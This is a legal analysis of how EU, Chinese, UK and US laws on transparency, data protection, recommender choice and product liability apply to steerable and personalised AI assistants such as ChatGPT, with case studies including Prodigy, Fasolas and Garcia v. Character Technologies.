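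A second experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues illustrates such testing. X has an "Explain this post" button that sends a post to the Grok model along with four guidelines. The researchers recreated the feature with 78 posts about abortion, ran each five times and classified the 1,170 resulting claims. Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. They then left out one guideline at a time. Including the full set, this meant testing five versions, whereas testing every possible subset of the guidelines would have meant 16. Without the guideline about "challenging mainstream narratives", the bias was no longer statistically significant.

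X wrote that guideline, but a user could type something very similar into a box of custom instructions. It took a purpose-built experiment to measure the effect of that one sentence, and the result holds for one model on one topic. If a law made providers explain the effects of users' instructions in this depth, view one would support a strong case against custom instructions. It would support a weaker case for the fixed assistant, because people can type the same sentence into an ordinary chat, and the provider would have to explain its effect there too.

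### The AI Act's duties

The AI Act has no such requirement. One of its Article 50 transparency duties, adding machine-readable marks, had a later deadline than the rest for existing systems. Providers of systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marks, while newer systems needed them immediately, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Both dates have now passed. Article 53, on general-purpose AI models, has applied since August 2025.

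The duties fall on different parties. In the table, a deployer is an organisation or person that uses an AI system for anything other than private, non-professional purposes.

| Duty | Who owes it | What makes the work grow |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1): tell people they are dealing with an AI | System provider | New systems |
| Article 50(2): mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form | System provider | New kinds of output, such as audio or video |
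| Article 50(3): tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | Adding such a feature |
| Article 50(4): disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest | Deployer | Publishing more such material |
| Article 53(1)(a): keep technical documentation | Model provider | New models, and possibly settings trained into them |
| Article 53(1)(b): inform developers who build on the model | Model provider | New models, capabilities or limitations |

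Only two of these duties come close to adding work for each new user setting. One is the emotion recognition duty, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* lists among the duties of deployers. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the duty doesn't cover a chatbot that infers from typed words that its user is upset. It probably does cover a voice assistant that detects this from the user's voice and softens its tone accordingly. Adding an automatic warmth setting of this kind could therefore create a new duty to give notice, but adding even a hundred ordinary tone settings would not.

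The other is technical documentation. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether Article 53 requires a provider to test whether its model nudges opinions in a certain direction, or to disclose it if it does. It is similarly unclear whether a provider must document how each tone setting affects accuracy or bias. If so, each added tone would mean more documentation. But a tone that consists only of a written instruction leaves the model unchanged, so it gives the provider little to document under Article 53.

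OpenAI gave its models a written instruction for the Nerdy style and also trained them to perform it, according to the company's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). One of the reward signals used in that training happened to favour metaphors about creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, these mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt, so users who had never opened the style menu saw some of them too.

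Under the Act's annex on documentation, providers must state what a model is "designed to optimise for", which seems to include a reward signal for one preset. So a trained setting may need an entry in the technical file, and explaining it honestly may mean explaining effects on people who did not select it. But the provider only has to show that file to regulators on request and does not have to write a notice for users. OpenAI also had a reason to investigate that was unrelated to the Act, since users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar.

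### Stored data and the GDPR

Memory adds more work than a tone preset because the GDPR requires companies to explain how they use personal data. Under Article 13, a company that collects personal data from someone must tell them such things as its legal ground, who receives the data and how long it will keep the data. Article 14 covers data that came from elsewhere. It could apply when an assistant reads a connected mailbox, since the emails contain information about their senders. The article has exceptions, including one for cases where informing people would take disproportionate effort. Article 15 gives people the right to see their data.

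A saved tone preset is probably also personal data, since it belongs to an identifiable account. But the company can explain it in a line: the user chose "Less warmth", and the service uses that value to adjust its replies and keeps it until the user changes it or closes the account. For memory, the company has to explain facts the user stated, summaries the system wrote and preferences it inferred, drawn from sources with different retention periods. The work of explaining grows with the kinds of data and the purposes they serve. A company could add ten more tones without adding a new kind of data, but connecting one new app might add several.

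The GDPR also has a more demanding duty to explain automated decisions. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. For such decisions, Articles 13 to 15 require "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the credit agency would not explain how it had reached its assessment.

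The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it has to give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

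This duty does not cover every personalised chatbot answer. Remembering that someone is vegan and suggesting a different breakfast, for example, has no legal or similarly significant effect. Covering every such answer would create a lot of work, because each explanation depends on the person's data and the particular result, so a company could not write one explanation and post it on a help page. The duty would matter if an employer let an assistant with memory reject job applicants, or a lender let one refuse loans. It applies because the system is used for a serious decision, so an assistant without memory that made the same decision from a person's application would also be covered.

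The law here may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Commission's wider November 2025 package would also amend the GDPR, and that the GDPR changes were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect.

### Explanations built into the product

ChatGPT already explains some of its personalisation. The memory summary gives a high-level view of what the system may use to personalise answers. A separate display called Sources can appear below an answer and show items that contributed to it, such as a past chat or an email. OpenAI does not say whether any law prompted these features, which also help users understand unexpected results, such as a restaurant search that returns only vegan options.

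A company that builds such a display pays for the software once, and the system then produces an explanation for each user without anyone writing it. A thousand more memories add almost nothing to the cost of explaining, but a new kind of source adds some, because the company has to connect it to the display and let users correct or remove what came from it.

OpenAI admits the main gaps in the display. The memory summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or derived from sources that ChatGPT does not show individually. Sources "may not show every factor that shaped a response". The controls might also surprise users. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to something less often but leaves the original in place, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

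To remove a remembered fact completely, a user may have to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files, and connected apps. Switching memory off still allows limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI needs a long help page to explain these controls, but only two short entries to explain the warmth setting. Much of the page's length comes from how the data stores interact. Each new store can need its own deletion instructions and a warning about what remains in the others.

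Sources also lists only inputs, whereas the court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* wanted the customer to understand how the data led to the result. ChatGPT users can get closer to that by asking the same question in an ordinary chat and in a temporary chat started with "Unpersonalized" selected, which leaves out memories and custom instructions. The difference between the answers is a rough version of the comparison the court suggested. One trial is weak evidence, since a model can word its answer differently each time even when nothing about the user has changed.

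## Laws that require or reward user choice

Providers can explain tone and style settings with little effort. Some laws even put a lighter legal burden on providers that offer steerability than on those that don't. Choice mandates penalise providers that leave out a required option. Other rules generally restrict a practice but relax the restriction when the user has asked for it, which gives providers a reason to let users ask.

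### Three choice mandates

Article 38 of the DSA, the rule on options without profiling, is one sentence long in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*. In August 2026, the European Commission counted 28 very large online platforms and search engines, the services to which the rule applies.

In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's request to free its online store from the Article 38 duty to offer recommendations without profiling. Amazon argued that customers would struggle to find products they wanted, and that small sellers would lose the exposure that profiling gives to niche goods. The court answered that users can keep the profiled version, or return to it if they dislike the alternative. It accepted that Article 38 interferes with Amazon's commercial expression, but only when a user chooses the version without profiling, and it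 held that consumer protection justified this interference.

The judgment is also relevant to view one, which lacks cost figures. The court agreed that the full set of duties on the largest platforms might be expensive. But Amazon and the German trade association supporting it complained of complex changes to their IT systems without estimating the cost, even in the economic study that Amazon submitted. This doesn't prove that the cost is small. An estimate might not have helped Amazon much, because the court added that consumer protection can justify even significant costs.

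China's mandate covers more providers because its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, have no size threshold. Article 17 requires a provider to offer either a version that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. The provider must also let users choose or delete the tags that describe them. Reviglio and Fabbri found that Douyin divided its "food delicacies" tag into four narrower interests, such as trying restaurants and buying ingredients. Douyin also lets users adjust how much each interest counts, which goes beyond the wording of the provisions, though it is unclear whether the company added this control for its users or for regulators.

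China's definition of algorithmic recommendation includes algorithms that generate or synthesise content, so its wording could cover a chatbot. The rule on tags fits a feed much better than a chatbot, because a chatbot may store information about a user as running text, with no tags to delete.

Section 15 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the largest services to give adults features that reduce how much they see of certain kinds of legal content, or that warn them about it, as far as is proportionate. This content includes material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and abuse aimed at characteristics such as race or disability. The services must also let adults filter out users who have not verified their identity.

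These duties apply only to "Category 1" services. A service falls in that category if it uses a recommender system and has more than 34 million monthly UK users, or more than 7 million if users can also forward or share posts. Ofcom, the regulator, planned to publish its register of these services in summer 2025 but postponed it while the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the thresholds in court. The duties concern content posted by other users, so they probably do not affect an ordinary conversation between one person and an assistant.

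| Law | Who must offer the choice | What the user can choose | What the provider must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 38 | Designated very large platforms and search engines | A version of each recommender system without profiling | Platforms: main parameters and options, under Article 27. Search engines: unsettled |
| China's 2022 provisions, Articles 16 and 17 | Providers of algorithmic recommendation in mainland China | An untargeted version or an off switch, and control of tags | That it uses such algorithms, their basic principles and purpose, and how they mainly work |
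| UK Online Safety Act, section 15 | Category 1 services | Filters or warnings for some legal content, and a filter for unverified users | Which features exist and how to use them, in the terms of service |

Article 38 forbids personalisation that users cannot turn off, and the Chinese switch-off rule has the same effect. A fixed product is still lawful under Article 38 if its only recommender system ignores personal data, because the service then already has an option without profiling. EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), about YouTube, implies the same reading by citing PeerTube, a video platform with no profiling, as a standard for compliance. View two's premise that a choice mandate makes the fixed version unlawful is therefore true of the British filters but not of Article 38, the DSA's best-known mandate.

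An assistant without memory would have little to do under Article 38, while one with memory may need a switch. This adds a cost to personalisation, though probably a small one. Suppose personalisation is worth *B* to the provider if everyone uses it, and a share *q* of users switch it off. If *D* is again the cost of building the feature and *S* the legal surcharge, including the cost of the switch, personalisation still pays when

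(1 − *q*)*B* > *D* + *S*

If a tenth of users switch off a memory feature, the provider keeps 90% of the benefit. Few providers would give up a valuable feature over that loss. But the provider loses some benefit with each user who switches it off, so it has a reason to make the version without memory hard to find or unpleasant to use.

### Article 38 and ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the first AI assistant that Article 38 will bind. The European Commission designated it in August 2026 and gave it four months to comply, by January 2027. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. As of early December 2026, the duty has not taken effect, so ChatGPT's current features don't show what Article 38 made OpenAI do, although OpenAI may have made some changes in anticipation.

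It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Under the DSA, a service is a search engine if people can use it to look through more or less the whole web and it "returns results in any format" (quoted in Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*). The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that meets this definition because it can search the web. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, concludes that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the part that talks.

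Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that many conversations involve no search. They think the chat function might still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. But Article 38 applies only to recommender systems, so a duty to assess the risks of chat would not require OpenAI to offer a choice of tone.

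ChatGPT's search is probably a recommender system under the DSA, at least where it selects and orders sources. The part of the definition that William Fry quotes includes prioritising information as a result of "a search initiated by the recipient of the service". Freshfields' *DSA decoded # 10* (2026) summarises the definition as covering systems used by an "online platform", which is a difficulty because the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. But Article 38 applies to search engines "that use recommender systems", and those words would be pointless if no search engine could have one.

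The written answer is a harder case. A conventional search engine returns a ranked list, whereas ChatGPT may merge six sources into two paragraphs and cite three of them. Choosing which three to cite looks like prioritising information. It is undecided whether choosing which facts to put in the first sentence also counts as prioritising.

If ChatGPT's search is never based on profiling, OpenAI doesn't need to add an option without it. But OpenAI says that memory can improve ChatGPT's search queries, for instance by adding someone's location or diet to a restaurant search. The personal data then affects the results even if they are ranked the same way for everyone.

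The GDPR's definition of profiling expressly mentions preferences and location, but it is open to interpretation. Freshfields reads Article 38 as requiring a version that does not use personal data to infer anything beyond what the user entered. On that reading, a search for vegan restaurants is not profiling if the user's custom instructions say "I'm vegan", but it may be if ChatGPT inferred this from months of recipe requests. In the Amazon case, the General Court used broader language, describing the option as offering products selected without any reliance on the collection of users' personal data, which might also rule out using a saved instruction. The court was not deciding that point, and no court has yet applied Article 38 to an assistant.

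Freshfields concludes that the duty in Article 27 of the DSA to explain recommender system parameters in the terms and conditions does not apply to search engines, even very large ones. The article's text, in Prighter's *Article 27 Recommender system transparency*, addresses "providers of online platforms", and the heading of its section uses the same words. The Council of the European Union's text shows that Article 24, in the same section, names search engines separately where it covers them.

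The opposing argument rests on Article 38's opening words, "In addition to the requirements set out in Article 27". EDRi reads them as extending Article 27's easy-access rule to the option that Article 38 requires. That reading fits YouTube, which is a platform. But Article 27 requires nothing of search engines, so for them the words could simply mean "besides whatever Article 27 already requires of you". This seems the more natural reading, but neither the Commission nor a court has settled it.

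If Freshfields is right, OpenAI must offer an unprofiled search but has no duty under Article 27 to describe it or to put the switch next to the search. The DSA's ban on deceptive design, another part of EDRi's complaint, also applies to online platforms. View two relies on a duty to offer the choice, a duty to explain it and a ban on hiding it, each supporting the others. For ChatGPT, the DSA may impose only the first, though the GDPR would still require OpenAI to explain how it uses personal data.

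An "Unpersonalized" temporary chat comes close to being enough in substance, because it leaves out existing memories, custom instructions and plugins. In practice, though, the user has to choose it before the conversation starts and cannot change the choice afterwards. If Article 27 applies, that fits badly with a right to modify the preferred option "at any time". The choice also covers only one conversation, whereas the Amsterdam court in *Bits of Freedom v Meta* expected a user's choice to last. If the user saves the chat, it becomes a regular one and follows the account's personalisation settings.

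Turning memory off altogether is a more lasting choice and perhaps a better candidate, if the user also leaves the custom instructions blank. But it removes memory from every conversation, not just from search. EDRi objects to a similar bundle at YouTube, where users must give up their watch history to avoid profiled recommendations. A switch that turned memory off only for searches would be more precise, but OpenAI's help page doesn't describe one. Both existing options still allow some safety uses of context. Whether those uses count as profiling under Article 38 would depend on whether they affect the search results.

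Article 38 requires an option not based on profiling for *each* recommender system, and search may not be the only one. Slaughter and May report that OpenAI has begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries, and Freshfields includes personalised ads among the outputs of recommender systems. If ad selection counts as a separate system within the designated service, OpenAI may need to offer a version of that without profiling too.

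The designation also brings a duty that could delay new options. OpenAI will have to assess systemic risks every year and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on them. Slaughter and May expect this to be a greater burden for AI providers, whose products change quickly. A far-reaching new form of memory might need such an assessment, but an eighth base style almost certainly would not. The duty applies whether or not the new function gives users more control, so a fixed assistant that gained a powerful new ability would also need an assessment.

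### Lighter rules for what the user asked for

The clearest American example of a rule that rewards user choice is Executive Order 14319, signed in July 2025. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It bars developers from deliberately building political slants into a model's answers, with an exception for judgments "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply the order and is known as M-26-04.

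Suppose a civil servant asks a model for the strongest conservative case against a new tax. The model may supply it because the user asked for it. The developer would breach the principle if it trained the model to insert the same case into every neutral summary of the tax.

The reward for offering lasting settings is smaller than this suggests. Every chat assistant takes prompts, so even one without lasting settings benefits from the exception. A custom instruction a user wrote last month probably also counts as prompting. An instruction that an agency's administrator wrote for all staff does not come from the end user, so the developer or agency might have to rely on the words "readily accessible", which the memo does not define. They could mean that a slant is allowed if the user can easily see the instruction behind it, in which case the exception rewards disclosure as much as choice.

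The memo's own disclosure rules affect steerability in both directions. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises such things as training, risks and test results
- resources for end users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to give feedback

An agency that wants to know more may also ask about the vendor's controls, and the memo's examples include "customizable system instructions". A vendor that offers them has one more thing to document. A footnote suggests that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds features, which is close to the conditional duty that proponents of view one worry about. But under another footnote, agencies may use the disclosures to compare bids if the tender included relevant criteria. A vendor with good controls could then win a contract partly because it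 had to describe them.

The risk for contractors is getting the explanation wrong. The memo says agencies should mark the relevant requirements as material to payment. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) warns that a failure could lead to contract termination, suspension from government work or liability under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. It also notes that many developers already publish some of this information. The memo offers a modest incentive, and only to the federal government's suppliers. It excludes national security systems and models under free open-source licences, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

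State laws on children's feeds distinguish more sharply between what users request and what a company infers. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars platforms from showing an "addictive feed" to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. Broadly, a feed is addictive if it selects or ranks other users' posts based on information associated with the user or their device. The Act exempts media the user "expressly and unambiguously requested", including posts from accounts they subscribe to, provided the platform does not also rank these using other data about the user. It also exempts the results of a specific search.

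California's SB 976, signed three months later, has a similar definition and exception. Under either law, a platform can show a 15-year-old the newest posts from the accounts she follows without asking her parents, but it needs their consent to show her posts chosen based on what she lingered on last week. Both laws therefore make the feed she requested easier to offer than the one based on her behavior, because the platform doesn't have to obtain consent and doesn't lose the teenagers whose parents refuse.

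In both laws, the exception refers to particular media and the people who create or post them, so a request for a topic, such as "more astronomy", fits less easily. Another exception covers information that the platform does not persistently associate with the user, which might protect a topic typed once but not one saved as a preference. A steerable feed could therefore lose its exemption once it saves the user's request. Legislatures that wanted to encourage lasting controls would have to write the exception differently.

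New York's Act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. She published draft rules in September 2025. California's law has survived its main court challenge so far. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left the feed provisions standing but blocked a separate rule about displaying "like" counts. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases. Until January 2027 the law depends on platforms knowing that a user is a minor. From then on, they must take reasonable steps to determine users' ages. In September 2026 California also enacted a ban on "addictive" social media for teenagers, which Lecher reported alongside SB 1119. The ban may leave SB 976 with fewer feeds to regulate.

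Neither feed law covers a chatbot's own answers, because both concern media that users generate or share. A law for assistants modelled on them would favour instruction-based settings over memory. Its treatment of custom instructions would be open to dispute, because the user writes them but the system stores them.

### One option, often a crude one

Supporters of view one can accept all these laws and still reply that a mandate secures only the option it requires. Once a provider has built that option, the law gives it no reason to build anything better, and the provider may have good reason to make the required option poor.

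EDRi's account of YouTube supports them. In February 2026 it found that a user who wanted recommendations without profiling had to pause their YouTube history, which took at least five steps on the web and seven in the Android app. YouTube didn't mention on any of the screens that such recommendations existed. Afterwards the home page was blank apart from a prompt to turn history back on, which took two clicks. Unprofiled suggestions did appear beside a video once it was playing, so YouTube evidently could produce them. EDRi is the complainant, and its claim that this breaks the law is an allegation, but the steps it describes are easy to check.

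The inequality above predicts this. YouTube earns more when people watch more, so it gains by keeping *q* low, and a blank page probably does that better than a good list of popular videos. The Amazon judgment does not rule out such a choice. In defending Article 38, the General Court stressed that the article contains no rules on how a provider presents products in the unprofiled version.

Still, results vary among companies under the same law. EDRi praises LinkedIn, which lets users choose between "Most relevant first" and "Most recent first" at the top of the feed. Article 38 cannot explain why one company built a visible menu and the other a blank page, but their commercial interests or their designers might.

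The further claim that a mandate does not help bring about finer controls is doubtful for platforms. The largest increase in legal work under Article 27 comes from having to provide an accessible control for switching between options. Article 38 already requires platforms that profile their users to build that control, so the only further legal work for a third option is describing it. A mandate for one crude alternative therefore reduces the work of adding another, but does not make it more profitable.

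Platforms have added finer controls that neither article requires. Reviglio and Fabbri mention Instagram's settings for limiting sensitive or political content, and a TikTok feed that shows more science and mathematics. They call such options useful but arbitrary, since the company decides which ones exist. They would like users to be able to set the percentage of personalised content in a feed, which no law requires platforms to offer. The Instagram and TikTok examples count against the idea that a mandate crowds out finer controls, and suggest that these controls depend on something other than the mandate.

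An assistant could offer a switch that turns off all personalisation, or a finer control that lets users keep the facts they typed in and exclude everything the system inferred. Whether Article 38 encourages the finer control depends on the meaning of profiling, which is unsettled. On Freshfields' reading, OpenAI could meet the requirement by offering a search guided only by the user's own instructions. On the General Court's broader wording, OpenAI might still need to offer a version that ignores those instructions, in which case the finer control would not count towards compliance.

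## Does giving users a choice raise or lower the provider's liability?

A provider that explains every setting and offers every option the law requires can still be sued by someone its product has harmed. The trade associations that argue for view one assume that each added feature increases this risk, but American courts have sometimes excused a manufacturer because an informed customer declined a safety feature. Most of the relevant cases concern message boards, vehicles and video feeds, so applying them to chatbot settings takes some guesswork.

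### Prodigy and the cost of taking control

Prodigy, a 1990s online service with at least two million subscribers, promoted itself as family-oriented. It automatically screened messages for offensive language and gave its "Board Leaders" a tool for deleting posts. When anonymous posts on its financial board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud, the firm sued for libel. In the Supreme Court of New York's *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a trial judge ruled that Prodigy was a publisher of its users' posts. CompuServe, a rival with little control over what it carried, had won a similar case. The judge attributed the difference to Prodigy's "conscious choice, to gain the benefits of editorial control". Because Prodigy deleted some posts, it became liable for every one it failed to catch (Quartz, 2026).

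The judge also rejected the concern that the ruling would lead other services to stop moderating. He thought this wrongly assumed that the market would not pay a service for its extra control and the greater legal exposure that came with it. In the notation of the earlier sections, he expected *B* to stay above *D* + *S*.

Stratton Oakmont dropped its $200 million suit that October (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements*, 1995), but Congress still changed the law in 1996. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith or give users the technical means to filter it themselves. A later amendment requires services to tell new customers that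 parental control tools are available. So American law has long rewarded services for offering one kind of user control while imposing a modest disclosure duty.

Prodigy's case resembles the steerability question because a company did something extra for its users and faced greater liability as a result. But Prodigy held the control itself, so a developer that alone decides how its assistant behaves is closer to Prodigy than one that lets users decide. Taken literally, the judge's reasoning would favour steerable assistants. However, an AI developer also builds the system that turns a user's instruction into an answer, and it keeps a good deal of control whatever the user picks.

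### When the buyer's choice protects the maker

New York's courts have worked out when a customer's decision protects a manufacturer. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built*, decided in 1999, a reversing school bus had severely injured a driver in her employer's yard. The manufacturer offered an alarm that sounded automatically in reverse, but the employer had bought ten buses without it. The employer thought the noise would annoy the yard's suburban neighbours and told its drivers to sound the horn instead, as the New York Court of Appeals' *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc* recounts. The injured driver argued that a bus without the alarm was defective. The court held that a product is not defective for lack of an optional safety device if three conditions hold:

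1. The buyer knows the product and its use thoroughly, and is actually aware that the device is available.
2. There are normal circumstances of use in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the device.
3. The buyer is in a position to balance the benefits and risks of going without it in the use the buyer has in mind.

Manufacturers are normally strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, because they know their products best. When all three conditions hold, the buyer is better placed to make this decision, and the manufacturer stays protected even if the buyer then handles the risk badly. In *Scarangella*, for example, there was no evidence that the driver of the reversing bus had sounded the horn.

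In *Fasolas*, decided in 2019, the buyer was not the user. Elias Fasolas rented a small Bobcat loader for two days and died when a tree entered its open cab. The rental company had paid about $22,000 for the loader but had not bought an optional door kit, which cost $800 to $1,000. The trial judge told the jury to consider whether the loader was reasonably safe for the rental market, and the jury awarded $1 million. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial of the claim against the manufacturer and distributor. It held that a rental company may know its customers well enough to decide which optional safety equipment to buy, and that putting every safety device on every rented machine could make them too expensive for occasional users. It did not decide whether Bobcat met the three conditions. Judge Rivera dissented, arguing that the renter was the one who needed the information, and that the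 evidence did not establish that he had it.

Under this doctrine, disclosing an option may later help the manufacturer win a case. Bobcat pointed to handbooks, safety manuals and a delivery checklist that mentioned the door kit. Without such evidence, a manufacturer would struggle to show that the buyer was "actually aware" of the option. View one leaves out this benefit and treats the work of explaining an option purely as a burden.

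### Turning off break reminders

Suppose a chatbot suggests a break after every hour of continuous use, and users can turn these reminders off. The optional equipment doctrine does not fit this case perfectly. Courts developed it in cases about machines that someone bought, and they might not extend it to a free app. The chatbot's user also turns off a safety feature that was on by default, whereas the bus company declined to buy a safety device.

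New York has a separate rule for customers who disable a safety device after the sale. Under *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the manufacturer is generally not liable for resulting injuries, but *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986) allows a claim if the manufacturer purposely built the product to work without the device. An off switch in a settings menu is clearly deliberate, so the provider would probably do better to rely on *Scarangella*.

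A 45-year-old novelist might write with the chatbot for four hours every morning and find the reminders distracting. She has seen them for weeks, so she is aware of the feature. Whether she is "thoroughly knowledgeable" depends on what the provider told her about the risks of long sessions, and a sentence about those risks beside the switch would help the provider. The second condition looks easy to meet, since drafting a novel without interruptions is a normal and fairly safe use. She also meets the third, because she knows her own habits better than the provider does.

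Her case becomes harder if her circumstances change. Someone who turned the reminders off in January to finish a book may by June be lonely, sleepless and talking to the chatbot through the night. The conditions concern the use the buyer had in mind when deciding, which favours the provider. But a bus company decides once about a machine whose dangers stay much the same, while an assistant's responses can change with its user's state and with the provider's updates to the model. A provider that wanted to keep the protection could ask users to confirm the choice every few months. Explaining the setting to users would also help, because the court excused manufacturers for a "well-considered decision", and dismissing an annoying pop-up is hardly well considered.

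A 15-year-old who turns off the same reminders probably fails the first and third conditions. He knows where the switch is, but he may have little idea why the reminders exist. The second condition could still hold, since a teenager doing homework is also a normal user. The third is the main obstacle, because few courts would find a 15-year-old well placed to weigh the risk of compulsive use against the nuisance of an interruption.

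A parent's decision might count instead. In *Fasolas* the court observed that people often buy products for others, such as family members. A mother who has linked her account to her son's, read a clear explanation and turned the reminders off may know enough about him to satisfy the third condition. Judge Rivera's objection would apply, since the son might know nothing about the risk.

The exception also covers only a device that is "not a required accessory". California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to give minors periodic break reminders and lets injured users sue, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. If a court in a state with such a law adopted New York's doctrine, it would have to treat the reminder as required for a user the provider knew to be a minor. Neither the minor nor a parent could then protect the provider by waiving it. The same switch could therefore reduce a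 provider's liability towards one user and increase it towards another, and a provider that doesn't know its users' ages can't tell which effect it will have.

### Output that user and provider shape together

Unlike a bus alarm, which either sounds or doesn't, a chatbot gives answers that depend on the user's words, the stored settings and the model. American courts have only begun to decide how to divide responsibility for those answers.

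*Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.*, a 2024 Third Circuit case, concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old girl who died after imitating a dangerous "challenge" in a video. TikTok had recommended the video on her For You Page, a feed that its algorithm assembles for each user. Because other people had made the video, TikTok relied on Section 230, which protects a service from liability only for information that someone else provides. The appeals court reasoned that the Supreme Court had recently treated a platform's curated feed as the platform's own expression under the First Amendment, so TikTok's recommendation was also its own speech under Section 230 and was not protected.

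A footnote in the judgment is more relevant to steerability than the main text. In it, the court said it reached its conclusion "specifically because" the recommendation did not depend on any specific input from the girl. If she had found the video through TikTok's search function, TikTok might have been more like a repository of other people's content, but the court left that question open. On this reasoning, a feed that shows what a user requested is easier to defend than one based on predictions of what the user wants. The state laws on children's feeds make a similar distinction.

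Other courts may not follow the ruling in *Anderson v. TikTok*. The judges acknowledged that it might conflict with an earlier decision of their own court and with decisions of several other federal appeals courts. Law professor Goldman (2024) objects in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* that justice is not served when courts hold the wrong entities liable. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) agrees with the outcome but not the reasoning. McBrien, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, thinks Section 230 does not bar claims about a company's own algorithmic design.

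In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled that the chatbot app Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The defendants had argued that the app was a service, so product liability law did not cover it. At that stage of the case, the judge had to take the plaintiff's allegations as true.

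Garcia's complaint listed users' inability to exclude indecent content as a design defect. Other alleged defects included the app's failure to confirm users' ages and its characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and typing "Uhm". The plaintiff in one of the first American lawsuits over a chatbot's design therefore claimed that the provider offered too little steerability in one respect. This supports view two, though the missing control would have limited what the system may produce, and a menu of personalities would not have addressed the complaint.

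Users could also steer the app by writing a name, description and definition for a custom character, and by creating personas for themselves that affected how characters treated them. Garcia's son used at least two personas. According to the complaint, custom characters still relied mainly on the company's programming and training data, and it was uncertain how much a persona changed. The judge declined to dismiss the design claims even though the boy had helped shape the conversations. On negligence, the judge found it enough that the defendants had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control it.

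No court will decide in that case whether the missing filter was a defect. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and that the court dismissed the suit but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026) adds that the companies also agreed to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms the court documents did not disclose.

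Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending design-focused analysis from social media to stand-alone AI systems. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warned that such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope. The case settled, which leaves both readings open. California also won a tentative ruling against TikTok in February 2026, when a judge found that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims about features that allegedly keep children scrolling, according to Bloomberg Law's *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge* (2026).

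The next rulings on chatbots will probably concern ChatGPT. A judge coordinated at least nine California lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raine family's, in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In its filings there, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", and the National Law Review expects the product liability claims to fail if the court accepts that description. In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The ruling was procedural, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News reports that the estate claims defective design and failure to warn, so the case could test whether a better explanation would have been enough to avoid liability.

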